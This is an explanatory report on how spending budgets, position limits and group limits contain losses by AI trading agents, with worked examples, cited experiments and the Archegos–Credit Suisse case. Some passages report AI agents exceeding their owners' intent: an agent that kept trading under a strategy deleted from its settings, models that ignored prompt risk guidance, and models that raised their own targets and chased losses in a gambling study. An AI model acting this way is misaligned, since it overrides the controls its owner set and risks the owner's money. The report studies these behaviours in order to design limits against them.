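The transfer reduced the bot's holding, so a position limit would not have blocked it. The intended tip was worth about $300, according to SolanaFloor, so a $500 cap on each transaction would have allowed the tip and blocked the transfer of the full balance, whichever explanation of the error is correct. But the cap would have to use market value, because at cost basis 52 million free tokens would count as almost nothing and the transfer would go through.

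Finder argues that the safeguards on retail platforms would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde, partly because the mistake happened too quickly for anyone to react. This is a good argument against relying on notifications, but a hard limit doesn't need anyone to react.

The case also shows how a thinly traded token can distort a percentage limit. If the wallet still held $50,000 of SOL, a limit of 10% of account value would have been $5,000 without the gifted tokens. Counting the tokens at $250,000 would have raised the limit to $30,000, but counting them at the $40,000 they fetched in a quick sale would have raised it to only $9,000.

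### Prediction Arena, January to March 2026

The most relevant live experiment, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), enforced a position limit in software. It gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, for 57 days. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a summary of its portfolio, could search the web, and decided what to trade. No person could override an individual trade, and the models could not borrow or add money. From February 9, they also traded on a second market, Polymarket.

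The software limited each model to 15% of its account value in any one market, which was $1,500 at the start. It measured the position at cost and the account at current prices, so the limit rose and fell with the account's value, but a drop in a contract's price did not by itself make room for more purchases. For the best early performer, a test version of xAI's Grok 4.20, the limit rose to about $1,733 when the account peaked in February and was about $1,200 at the end.

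Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop a model from losing everything on one trade, because they could not measure how well it traded over time if it had no money left. A model that started with $10,000 and lost the maximum bet six times in a row would have about $3,770 left under a limit of 15% of current value, compared with $1,000 under a fixed limit of $1,500.

The limit can also hold back a model that is right. In the paper's example, an event has a 90% chance of happening and the contract price is 60 cents. The Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet size that maximizes long-run growth when the probability is known, gives a stake of (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 75% of the account. Even a quarter of that, the fraction Raven-Agent uses to allow for errors in its forecasts, is about 19%. So the 15% limit would restrict a cautious trader with an excellent forecast as well as a reckless one with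 a bad forecast. The software had no reliable way to distinguish them in advance. When the models added to positions they already held, some were right more than 80% of the time and others less than 40%.

On Kalshi, the check also has to recognize when an order closes a position, because a trader exits by buying the opposite side of the same contract. The exchange then cancels the two sides against each other and pays the trader $1 per pair. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 limit has bought 1,500 "yes" contracts at 60 cents, for $900, and wants to get out when "no" costs 70 cents. It has to spend $1,050 on "no" contracts to receive $1,500. If the software counts this as a new purchase, the total is $1,950, so the limit blocks the order and the agent can't exit its losing position.

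All six models lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting balance. The largest loss on a single position held until the outcome was known was $927.64, by the Grok 4.20 test version. A losing contract pays nothing, so the position must have cost about that much, which was below the limit throughout the experiment. The limit may therefore have had little effect on the losses that occurred. It may also have blocked larger bets that would have lost more, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many orders it blocked, and no models traded without it. The limit was meant to keep the models able to trade, and all six still could at the end, but that might have been true without the limit.

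Wang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that limits in software held while the models frequently ignored the risk guidance in their prompts. Zhang and colleagues do not report that the models ignored this guidance, so the experiment only weakly supports that claim, even if the claim is plausible.

### Many bad positions, each within the limit

A 15% limit still lets an agent commit its whole account. With $10,000, it can open six positions of $1,500 and a seventh of $1,000. In Prediction Arena, Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost $3,050 over 664 trades, about twice the $1,500 it could put into any one market at the start. Its account peaked within a day and then declined steadily for the rest of the first phase because most of its predictions were wrong.

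Positions in separate markets can also lose money at the same time. On February 11, the Grok 4.20 test version lost 8.99% of its account in less than six hours when several related positions settled against it. The limit applied to each market separately, so it did not restrict the combined size of related positions.

The example account has the same gap. With only the $1,000 position limit, the agent could invest the full $10,000 in ten companies because of one mistaken idea. It could also lose money gradually by buying $1,000 of one company's shares, selling them at a $100 loss and moving on to another company. After doing this fifty times, it would have lost half the account without ever exceeding the limit.

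## What the two limits allow when they are combined

Enforcing the $3,000 budget and the $1,000 position limit together stops the agent in the example account from putting all $10,000 into ten bad companies or $3,000 into one. This guarantee is exact only within a single 30-day window in which the agent starts with nothing but cash, only buys, and pays for everything in full. It also requires that the software measure positions at cost and that there be no fees.

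### The most the agent can lose

As before, B is the budget and L is the position limit. To spend all of B, the agent needs at least B/L positions, rounded up to a whole number, because with fewer, at least one would exceed L. The example account needs $3,000/$1,000, or three positions. With a budget of $3,500, it would need four.

If one company's shares become worthless, the agent loses at most L, or $1,000. If everything it bought becomes worthless, it loses at most B, or $3,000, and the account still has $7,000 in cash. Between these extremes, if k of the companies each lose a fraction d of their value and the rest hold steady, the loss is at most

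d × min(kL, B)

A 40% fall can cost up to $800 if it hits two companies and up to $1,200 if it hits three. The maximum stays at $1,200 if it hits four or five, because the budget has run out. These maximums hold regardless of why the agent bought the shares or how likely they were to fall.

Allowing sales weakens the guarantee for a single company. Suppose the agent buys $1,000 of a company's shares, sells them for $600 after a 40% fall, and then does this twice more with the same company. It loses $1,200, although the shares it held at any one time never cost more than $1,000. The budget blocks a fourth purchase, so the maximum total loss is still $3,000 plus trading costs, but the agent could now lose all of that on one company. An owner who wants to prevent this can apply L to everything the agent has spent on a company in the last 30 days, whether or not it still holds the shares.

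The most the agent can lose also depends on what it already holds. If it starts with $6,000 of shares from earlier months, those can fall too, and the maximum loss is $9,000.

### How concentrated the purchases can be

The number of positions is a poor guide to how widely an agent has spread its money. With only the budget in place, it could buy $2,800 of one company and $100 of each of two others. A better measure takes each position's share of the total spent, squares it, and adds up the results:

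H = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

Economists call this the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It equals 1 when all the money is in one asset and falls as the money spreads out. *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* (2025) gives the example of 20 equal holdings, for which H is 20 × 0.05², or 0.05. Dividing 1 by H gives the effective number of positions, which *Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026) uses to express concentration as a number of equal holdings. For the lopsided purchases above, H is about 0.87 and the effective number is 1.15.

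Once the agent has spent the whole budget, no share can exceed L/B. Each term wᵢ² is therefore at most (L/B) × wᵢ, and adding up the terms gives

H ≤ (L/B) × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = L/B

because the shares add up to 1. In the example account L/B is 1/3, so by this measure the money is always spread at least as widely as three equal positions. The agent reaches the maximum by buying exactly $1,000 of each of three companies.

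Holdings can be more concentrated when only part of the budget has been spent. By the same proof, H is at most L/S, where S is the amount spent so far, and this bound is higher when S is smaller. After spending $1,500, the agent could have $1,000 in one company and $500 in another, which makes H about 0.56 and the effective number of positions 1.8. After spending $1,000 or less, it could have everything in one company. An alert that goes off whenever H exceeds 1/3 would therefore go off after every new account's first purchase.

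A more concentrated portfolio can put fewer dollars at risk. Suppose the companies' annual share returns are independent and each has a standard deviation of 30%. The portfolio's standard deviation in dollars is then 30% of the square root of the sum of the squared position sizes. That is about $335 for the $1,000 and $500 positions, and about $520 for three positions of $1,000. The two-position portfolio is more concentrated but less risky because it invests only half the budget.

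The reason to limit concentration is to contain the damage from one bad holding. Spreading purchases more widely doesn't make them better investments. *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction* found no statistically significant relationship between H and the later performance of portfolios that language models had built.

### When one of the limits is redundant

If L is at least as large as B, the position limit has no effect in this simple case, because the agent runs out of budget before any holding can exceed L. The limit starts to matter in later windows, when the budget has reset and the agent still has its earlier holdings.

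The budget can be redundant as well. If the owner approves only two companies for trading, the position limit caps total purchases at $2,000, so the agent can never use the last $1,000 of its budget. More generally, the budget has no effect when the number of approved assets times L is no more than B, or when the account has less cash than B. Both cases assume that the agent never sells. If it does, it can reuse the same cash and the same room under the position limit, and of the two limits, only the budget caps its total purchases.

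A limit on the number of open positions can have a similar effect. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four crypto trading agents built by their company, Hygentra. Each agent could hold at most five open positions. Combined with a $1,000 position limit, a rule like this would cap total holdings at $5,000 at cost. But it would keep H from falling below 0.2, since five equal positions are the most diversified portfolio it allows. A cap on the total amount is better for an owner who wants the agent to make many small purchases.

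### Which failures each limit contains

The table shows the most that each kind of failure could cause an agent with $10,000 in cash to spend in 30 days. "Both limits" means the position limit and the budget, with no order cap.

| Failure | Order cap alone ($250) | Position limit alone ($1,000) | Budget alone ($3,000) | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of the wrong size | $250 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
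| Repeated buying of one company | $10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Order loop across many companies | $10,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Many bad companies, all held | $10,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Churn | No fixed maximum | No fixed maximum | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Adding the order cap to both limits changes only the first row, where it reduces the maximum to $250. The cap is therefore the least effective of the three against repeated errors, but it is the only one that acts on a $900 order meant to be $250. None of the limits can stop a $250 purchase of the wrong company, but they keep similar mistakes from adding up.

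The budget matters most in the last three rows, and the position limit matters most in the second. The maximums in these rows are amounts spent, so the loss is usually smaller. If trading costs are 0.5% per round trip, an agent that repeatedly buys and resells shares, spending $3,000 in total, loses $15 to those costs. An agent that spends $3,000 on shares that all fall by 40% loses $1,200.

### When separate positions fall together

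If the agent spends its whole budget, the position limit forces it to spread the money over at least three companies, but this helps little if they all lose value for the same reason. The budget still caps the total loss at $3,000, but it is unclear how much dividing that money protects the owner.

The answer depends on the correlation between the holdings, written ρ, which is 1 when their returns always move together in proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Suppose the agent divides its money equally among n assets, each with standard deviation σ, and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the combined return, which is the square of its standard deviation, has n terms of σ²/n² for the individual assets and n(n−1) terms of ρσ²/n² for the pairs. Adding them up and taking the square root gives

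σ√(1/n + (1−1/n)ρ)

| Correlation | Risk with 3 positions | Risk with 10 positions | Risk with 50 positions | Independent positions that 10 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58σ | 0.32σ | 0.14σ | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.68σ | 0.53σ | 0.46σ | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.93σ | 0.91σ | 0.90σ | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, ten positions have about half the risk of one. At 0.8, they have about nine-tenths of the risk, and adding another 40 positions makes almost no difference. If σ is 30% a year, $3,000 in a single company has a standard deviation of $900. Dividing the $3,000 among ten companies reduces the standard deviation to about $476 at a correlation of 0.2, but only to about $815 at 0.8.

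In ordinary conditions, large US stocks are closer to the lower figure. *Large-Scale Streaming Portfolio Optimization with Pauli Correlation Encoding* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.278 between the daily returns of 300 S&P 500 companies over five years. At that correlation, ten equal positions would have a risk of about 0.59σ. The average for a set of 1,601 companies over the same period was 0.230. These averages cover all pairs, and an agent that favors one industry would probably choose companies whose returns are more closely correlated.

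Correlations also tend to rise when diversification would be most useful. *From sectorial coarse graining to extreme coarse graining* (2025) found that average correlations among S&P 500 stocks were highest around crashes, including those of 2010 and 2020. *Lower spectrum of financial correlation matrices* (2026) used a different measure and estimated that, in the most severe market events, a set of ten sector portfolios offered only about three independent investments. Even an agent that bought equal amounts of every sector would have had much less protection than ten independent investments would provide.

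Language models may be bad at accounting for correlations between positions. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated portfolios of 51 US stocks and asked each for 40 hourly allocations. In at least two of them, GPT-5.5 set target weights totaling 160% of the account for Alphabet's two share classes, which had a correlation of 0.994. In another, it set the same total for the oil companies ExxonMobil and Chevron, with a correlation of 0.905. Gemini set a total of 100% for the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's, with a correlation of 0.924. The models mostly justified these choices by each company's recent performance and rarely mentioned how the stocks moved together.

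Software outside the models cut the approved weights for these pairs to less than 10% using an 8% limit on each stock and a limit on turnover, with no specific check for correlation. Xue also counts how often the software reduced a request, but those counts are weaker evidence because they cannot reflect only bad judgment about correlation. A strategy of buying and holding all 51 stocks triggered 2,040 reductions, more than Gemini's 1,200.

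The experiment also shows that H can greatly overstate diversification. The GPT-5.5 portfolio had an H of 0.045, equivalent to about 22 equal positions. But Xue estimates from the average correlation of 0.219 that all 51 stocks together provided only as much diversification as 4.56 independent ones. The formula above gives about 4.3. Xue's estimate is higher because it is 1 divided by the average correlation, which is exact only for an unlimited number of stocks.

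### Limiting groups of related positions

A group limit, G, caps the combined size of positions likely to lose money together. The software checks it the same way as the limit for a single position, but adds up holdings and open buy orders across the group.

If the owner allows at most $1,500 in any one industry, the agent must buy in at least two industries to spend the full $3,000. An industry-wide fall of 40% then costs at most $600, compared with $1,200 if the agent could buy only bank shares. The earlier proof also applies to groups, so when every asset belongs to exactly one group and the agent has spent the whole budget, the sum of the squared group shares is at most G/B, or 0.5. Within a single window, the group limit G restricts the agent further only if it is smaller than the budget B. If G is no larger than the position limit L, the position limit is redundant, because the group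 limit already keeps every holding to L or less.

The owner has to decide which holdings to group together. Xia and colleagues list limits by sector and by counterparty, the other party to a trade, among the checks that software can make before sending an order. Sectors are an easy starting point, but a company may belong to more than one. Amazon, for example, depends on both retail and cloud computing. Counting the full value of an Amazon holding in both sectors is the cautious choice, because a fall in either business would affect the whole holding.

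For crypto, finer categories may not help much. *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* (2026) found that pairs of crypto assets remained dependent in extreme moves even after accounting for every other asset in the study, and that the usual token categories broke down under stress. An owner worried about a crash should probably treat all crypto other than dollar tokens as one group.

An alternative is to limit value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Unlike a group limit, this estimate can account for small differences in correlation, and the owner doesn't have to sort assets into related and unrelated. But it can be badly wrong in a crash. *Crashing Together, Rallying Apart* concludes that risk models based on ordinary covariances, which measure how assets move together, understate the probability of a market-wide crypto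 crash about eightfold at the 5% level, and by far more for rarer crashes. A group limit doesn't require probabilities, so it is the better default for an owner who can't estimate them reliably.

Setting G at a useful level can still be hard. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Kalshi, between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather markets. One limit for all weather would have been very restrictive, since the high temperatures in New York and Miami are different events. A limit for each city and day would make more sense, because several contracts can depend on the same temperature.

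A group limit also might not have reduced the largest sudden loss in the experiment. The Grok 4.20 test version lost $917 on its related positions on February 11. Its account had been worth about $10,196, so the 15% limit allowed it to put about $1,529 into a single market. It therefore lost less on all the related positions together than it could have lost on one position of the maximum size, and a group limit of $2,000 might not have blocked any of the trades. Zhang and colleagues list correlation checks among their planned improvements.

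### A two-tier limit in European fund law

The European Union's *Directive 2009/65/EC* (2009), which is still in force, limits how much investment funds known as UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities) can put into one issuer. The rule's wording is in *Article 52*, a page in the online rulebook of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

A fund may invest up to 5% of its assets in securities from one issuer. Member states can raise this limit to 10%, but the holdings in issuers that each account for more than 5% may then total no more than 40% of the fund's assets. Fund managers call this the 5/10/40 rule.

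A fund that invests everything in ordinary shares under this rule needs at least 16 issuers. Holdings above 5% can total at most 40% of the fund, so at least 60% has to be in holdings of 5% or less, which takes at least 12 issuers. The remaining 40% takes at least four more, at 10% each. With only three holdings of 10%, the other 70% would take 14 issuers, for a total of 17. With no holdings above 5%, the fund would need 20.

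The 16-issuer portfolio has an H of 4 × 0.10² + 12 × 0.05², or 0.07, equivalent to about 14 equal positions. A flat 10% limit would allow as few as ten issuers, while a flat 5% limit would require at least 20 and prevent larger investments in a manager's best ideas. The article also has exceptions that can reduce the number of issuers. For example, member states can allow a fund to invest up to 35% of its assets in securities from one government, and a fund can keep up to 20% on deposit with one bank.

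An owner could use the same structure for an agent. In the example account, the ordinary position limit might be $500, but the agent could hold up to $1,000 in a company as long as its positions above $500 total no more than $1,000. The agent could then have only one position above $500, and it would need at least five companies instead of three to spend the full $3,000. The maximum H would fall from 0.33 to 0.22.

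The 40% limit doesn't solve the correlation problem, because it groups holdings by size and not by what could make them fall. A fund could satisfy it with shares in 16 unrelated banks. Article 52 does treat companies that publish consolidated accounts together as one issuer, and lets member states allow up to 20% in such a group. This stops a fund from avoiding the issuer limit by buying several subsidiaries of one parent, but it doesn't apply to separate companies in the same industry.

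### Raven-Agent's five constraints

Besides the caps on individual trades, total exposure and related contracts, Wang and colleagues gave Raven-Agent two rules that respond to losses.

| Constraint | What it does | What the replay of past trades tested |
|---|---|---|
| Trade cap | Limits the notional value of each trade | No comparison with and without it |
| Total exposure cap | Limits the combined notional value of open positions | No comparison with and without it |
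| Event cap | Limits the money in correlated contracts on one event | Only in combination with other filters |
| Stop-loss | Closes a position whose loss exceeds a set fraction of its cost | Not tested, because the replay held every position until the outcome or a fixed valuation date |
| Drawdown halt | Blocks new positions when the account has fallen too far from its peak | No separate result |

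The event cap is a group limit, and one of the agent's archived decisions, from March 20, 2026, shows why the agent needs one. The agent was considering contracts on whether the price of crude oil would reach $100, $105, $110 or $120 by the end of the month. "No" on the $100 contract cost 34.6 cents, and the agent estimated its probability at 82%. The Kelly formula gives a stake of 72.5% of the account, and a quarter of that is 18.1%, or $1,812 of a $10,000 account. Similar stakes on "no" at all four prices would have put over $7,000 into one prediction about oil, and the agent would have lost it all if the price had reached $120. The agent screened out the overlapping contracts before deciding how much to stake, but a hard event cap would limit the total even if the screening failed.

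The event cap does not cover related outcomes in different events. The agent recommended three bets that day: that oil would not reach $100, that Bitcoin would not fall to $65,000, and that Benjamin Netanyahu would not leave office by June 30. The markets were separate, but each bet was against a dramatic event, and a major international crisis could affect more than one of them. Only the total exposure cap limits the agent's combined loss on all three.

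Wang and colleagues' replay compared five trading policies. The 58 flat $10 stakes that lost $62 returned −10.7%. Trading only when the forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points improved the return to −9.3% over 48 trades. The full set of checks, still with $10 stakes, left 42 trades and a return of −4.7%. The checks rejected trades for old data, low confidence, too few buyers and sellers, or too much money in one event, so how much the event cap contributed is unclear from this result. The improvement may also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the return was −24.7% to 3.2% without the checks and −20.6% to 11.5% with them.

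The only profitable policy made the same 42 trades but sized them with the quarter-Kelly formula. It returned 15.9%, with an interval of 3.8% to 30.0%. The same trades passed the same checks with $10 stakes and lost money, so the profit came from the stake sizes and is not evidence that the limits work. The interval is probably too narrow, because Wang and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual trades as if their outcomes were independent.

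Naja and colleagues provide some evidence on stop-losses. Their agents declared an exit price for each position, and 97.5% of the total amount lost was within those declared levels. 23 of 24 runs also kept to the limit of five open positions. But this is a company's study of its own product, and only 18% of the 2,627 positions involved real orders. In the simulated trades, the software could exit at the live price without having to find a buyer. The protection also depended on a configuration setting, which switched off automatic stop-losses from August 13 to 25. On a prediction market, a stop-loss can fail even when switched on, because news that settles the question can take a contract from 60 cents to almost nothing before anyone will buy it.

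Raven-Agent's constraints do not include a cumulative spending budget. Its total exposure cap does not prevent repeated buying and selling, so trading costs could keep reducing the account balance until the drawdown halt took effect. But unlike with a 30-day budget, positions count toward the cap for as long as they stay open.

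## How permitted trades build up into overexposure

An agent can obey both limits and still end up with exposure its owner never meant to allow, because the budget renews, prices move and sales make room for new purchases.

### A budget that renews

Suppose the agent buys $3,000 of shares on day 1 and sells nothing. It can buy another $3,000 on day 31 and again on day 61, then spend the last $1,000 in the account on day 91. The owner approved $3,000 a month but set no limit on the total invested, and the position limit only makes the agent spread the money over at least ten companies. If all the shares then fall by 40%, the account loses $4,000, compared with $1,200 if they had fallen during the first month.

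How much builds up depends on how long the agent keeps what it buys. For an agent that trades at a steady pace,

average amount invested, at cost = spending per day × average number of days held

A budget of $3,000 per 30 days allows $100 a day. If the agent holds its shares for three days on average, it has about $300 invested at a time. If it holds them for 100 days, it has the whole $10,000 invested.

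Some language-model agents hold positions so briefly that budget renewal would hardly matter. The median holding time in Barton and colleagues' fleet was about two hours over four days in August 2026. The slowest of the four agents that Naja and colleagues studied had a median of 57 hours. If 57 hours were the average instead, an agent spending $100 a day would have only about $240 invested at a time.

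But a short median holding time can hide a few positions that the agent never sells, and those may be the losing ones. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model agents in a simulated market were more likely to sell holdings that had gained than holdings that had lost, even after accounting for the agents' own price expectations. In human investors, this is called the disposition effect. An agent with the same habit would accumulate losing positions while the renewed budget paid for new purchases.

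A budget that renews can also keep funding a strategy that the owner has dropped, whereas a one-time budget would eventually run out. One agent in Barton and colleagues' fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its settings, and it still cited the deleted text three weeks later.

### Prices that rise after the purchase

Now suppose the agent buys $1,000 of one company's shares and the rest of the account stays at $9,000. If the share price quadruples, the holding is worth $4,000 in an account worth $13,000, so it has grown from 10% of the account to 31% without another purchase. In general, if a holding starts as a fraction w of the account and its price multiplies by m while everything else stays flat, its new share is

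mw / (1 − w + mw)

When the agent bought the shares, a 50% fall would have cost $500. It would now cost $2,000, or about 15% of the account.

The owner would still be $1,000 ahead after that fall, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the position alone. The purchase can never cost more than $1,000 of the original deposit. But the owner could get the $4,000 by selling, and a limit set to keep any one company from dominating the account is no longer doing so.

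A holding's share of the account can also rise because the other holdings lose value, which is less worrying. If this holding stays at $1,000 while the other $9,000 falls by half, its share rises from 10% to 18%, but the owner has no more dollars at risk in that company than before.

### Buying more of a falling asset

If the software measures a position at its market value, a fall in price makes room under the limit for another purchase. For example, an agent that buys $1,000 of shares and restores the holding to $1,000 each time the price halves spends another $500 each time.

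| Share price | Value before purchase | New purchase | Total spent | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $25 | $500 | $500 | $1,500 | $500 |
| $12.50 | $500 | $500 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $6.25 | $500 | $500 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $3.13 | $500 | $500 | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The agent has lost twice the position limit on one company without ever holding more than $1,000 of its shares. It has also stayed within the $3,000 budget, even if it made all the purchases in one month. If it had made only the first purchase, it would have lost $937.50.

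Buying more often makes the loss larger. If the agent tops up continuously, each small percentage fall costs it that percentage of L, the position limit, and it then replaces the money. Adding up these losses as the price falls from P₀ to P gives

L × ln(P₀/P)

For the same fall to one-sixteenth of the starting price, the loss is about $2,770. The agent would have to spend about $3,770, so the budget would prevent some of that spending if the fall took less than 30 days, but might not if it took longer.

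Setting the limit at 10% of the account's current value helps only a little. The limit shrinks as the account loses money, but if the position halves in value four times and the agent tops it up to the limit each time, the agent still loses about $1,855.

A limit measured at cost blocks these top-ups, but it resets after a sale. When a $1,000 holding has fallen to $500, the agent can sell all of it and immediately buy $1,000 of the same shares, which has the same effect as a $500 top-up. If the price halves four times and the agent does this each time, it has again lost $2,000 and holds $1,000 of shares.

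A budget that counts gross purchases stops this sooner than it stops top-ups. The agent has to buy $1,000 each time instead of $500, so its third purchase uses up the $3,000 budget, by which point it has lost $1,000. A budget that counts net outlay would allow all five purchases, because the four sales bring in $2,000. If the price falls slowly, even the gross budget only delays the agent.

### Do language models chase losses?

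These worked cases matter more if agents tend to respond to a loss by risking more. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) used a simulated slot machine to test for this tendency in six small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The figures below come from the version revised for a 2026 conference.

Each game started with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake, so the expected loss was 10 cents per dollar bet. The model could stop at any time. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could choose any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100. Lee and colleagues combined each betting rule with 32 different sets of instructions and ran 1,600 games per model under each rule.

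The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and in 5% to 72% with variable bets. LLaMA's rate rose the most, from 0.4% to 72.3%. After a single loss, the models that could choose their bets increased the fraction of their remaining money at stake by an average of 58%. With fixed bets, that fraction rose by 10%, only because a $10 bet is a larger fraction of a smaller balance.

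Part of the difference in bankruptcies could come from larger bets, since a player who bets $100 can lose everything at once. To check this, Lee and colleagues gave three models the same maximum bet under both rules. The models had to bet the maximum each time under one rule and could bet any amount up to it under the other. At all four maximums tested, the models went bankrupt more often when they could choose the amount, by 7 to 45 percentage points. When GPT-4o-mini could bet up to $70, it bet only about $15 to $20 on average, but it kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds.

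A further test on LLaMA suggests that bankruptcy depends on what the model decides after a loss. With a $70 maximum, LLaMA went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep its first bet, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet every round. But being able to change bets may also make a model more willing to start playing. In a related comparison, LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of 100 games when the stake was fixed.

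Unlike in a market, where a trader who buys more after a fall may be right, the best decision at the slot machine was always to stop when the models knew the odds. The experiment also doesn't show how the much more capable models of 2026 would behave. The experiment is most relevant to the choice of limits. The maximum bet worked like an order cap, and it did not prevent a long series of modest losing bets. A $30 cap on the total amount bet per game would have made bankruptcy impossible, because a player who started with $100 would have had at least $70 left.

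Newer evidence from trading agents gives less reason to worry about loss-chasing, though it does not settle the question. Naja and colleagues compared trades that their agents opened after a win, after one loss and after two losses in a row, and found that the declared risk stayed stable. However, they measured risk as the distance between the purchase price and the planned exit price, so they would not have detected an increase in risk if an agent doubled its stake after a loss and kept the same exit price.

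Barton and colleagues found that leverage, the ratio of a position's notional value to the money backing it, depended mainly on a five-level risk setting that the customer chose. Recent gains or losses had no comparable effect. The agents tended to chase rising prices, opening positions in assets that had risen by more than 0.75% in the past hour about 2.5 times as often as expected from the availability of such assets. Neither group reports how often agents added to losing positions, the behavior that gets around a limit measured at market value.

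### Limits raised after a run of gains

An owner can also cause overexposure by raising the position limit after the agent makes a profit. Suppose the limit starts at $1,000 and the owner raises it by $500 after each profitable month. In each of the first three months, the agent invests the maximum in one company, gains 10% and sells, earning $100, $150 and $200. In the fourth month it invests $2,500, the price falls by 40%, and it loses $1,000, leaving the account down $550 overall. If the limit had stayed at $1,000, the same decisions would have earned $300 and then lost $400, leaving the account down $100.

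Past gains may not be good evidence of an agent's skill. In Barton and colleagues' fleet, the agents' ranking in one period was almost unrelated to their ranking in the next, with a correlation of 0.018. A long trading record can also cover a narrow range of market conditions. Naja and colleagues' agents closed 2,627 positions over six and a half months, but prices were highly volatile on only 34 of the 208 days.

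A limit set as a percentage of the account's current value rises as the account grows, without anyone deciding to raise it. When the quadrupled holding takes the account to $13,000, a 10% limit lets the agent put $1,300 into any other company. The agent can keep those positions if the account later shrinks.

Letting the agent choose its own stopping point is probably worse. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues had the same six models choose between stopping and three losing gambles. When the prompt told a model to set its own profit target, it raised the target during play in almost half of the games, compared with 11% to 17% without that instruction. The bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%. A trading agent that can revise its own limits may also raise them as it trades.

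### Archegos and Credit Suisse, 2020 to 2021

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted in March 2021. Archegos was a family office, a private firm investing the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. The bank had let Archegos exceed its risk limits for months and had loosened some of them to accommodate it. The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a special committee of the bank's board.

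Archegos made many of its bets through stock swaps, in which the bank pays the client if the stock's price rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The client deposits margin to protect the bank in case the client cannot pay. Until 2019, Archegos's margin was typically 15% to 25% of a swap's value. Archegos then asked for better terms, and the bank cut the standard rate to 7.5%. With $100 million of margin, a client can hold $500 million of swaps at a 20% rate and about $1.33 billion at 7.5%. The new terms called for extra margin on positions that were large relative to daily trading in the stock, but the bank never collected it.

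The margin also stayed fixed in dollars when prices rose. If a $100 million position doubled in value, the original $7.5 million margin covered only 3.75% of it. By September 2020, the average margin on Archegos's swaps was 5.9%. Its positions at the bank were worth $9.5 billion that month, counting bets on both rising and falling prices, and about $21 billion the following March.

Credit Suisse had two main limits on its risk from Archegos. One was a $20 million limit on "potential exposure", an estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes. This estimate reached $528 million in August 2020. The other was a $250 million limit on the bank's loss, after margin, in a simulated market crash. The simulated loss had reached $828 million in July.

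Neither limit blocked trades. The bank's traders accepted orders without checking potential exposure, which they left to a separate risk team. Many risk staff distrusted the exposure estimate because a recent change of method had produced errors. Another rule required approval for any single-stock swap above $250 million, but the committee could not establish whether this covered a series of smaller trades that together exceeded the threshold.

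The bank repeatedly changed the tests and limits to accommodate Archegos:

- From September 2020, it measured the crash loss with a milder scenario, in which developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit.
- In October, the subsidiary that held the swaps temporarily raised its own limit for Archegos from $400 million to $900 million. It extended the increase in November.
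- In December, the bank moved the swaps to another subsidiary with a standard limit of $800 million, which Archegos immediately exceeded.
- In early 2021, the bank raised the potential exposure limit to $50 million, just above the latest estimate of $46 million, and the crash limit to $500 million. The same review downgraded Archegos's credit rating.

The new potential exposure limit lasted only days. Estimated potential exposure rose from about $30 million in early January to $529 million in mid-February, although a risk manager noted that Archegos's swap positions had not changed materially. Analysts at the bank attributed the increase mainly to rising prices and fixed margin.

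Archegos posted another $500 million of margin in February. But under the rules the bank already applied to Archegos's ordinary share portfolio, the swaps would have required about $3 billion more. The bank proposed less strict terms, and Archegos ignored them. Between March 11 and 19, while waiting for an answer, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of margin above the required minimum.

The following week, shares in the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, began to fall sharply. Tencent Music, another large position, fell 20% on March 24. The next day Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion, which Archegos could not pay. Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. Credit Suisse declared a default on March 26 and began selling. Its loss was more than 340 times the roughly $16 million in revenue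 it had earned from Archegos in 2020. The collapse cost Wall Street firms about $10 billion in total, according to Hetzner (2021).

Archegos had an informal position limit of 10% of its capital, measured at cost, but in December 2020 its five largest long positions were worth 175% of its capital. It seems more likely that Archegos did not follow the limit than that rising prices alone made the positions this large. Gains on a position also add to the fund's capital, so five positions that cost at most half of its capital could not have grown to exceed all of it unless Archegos had lost heavily elsewhere.

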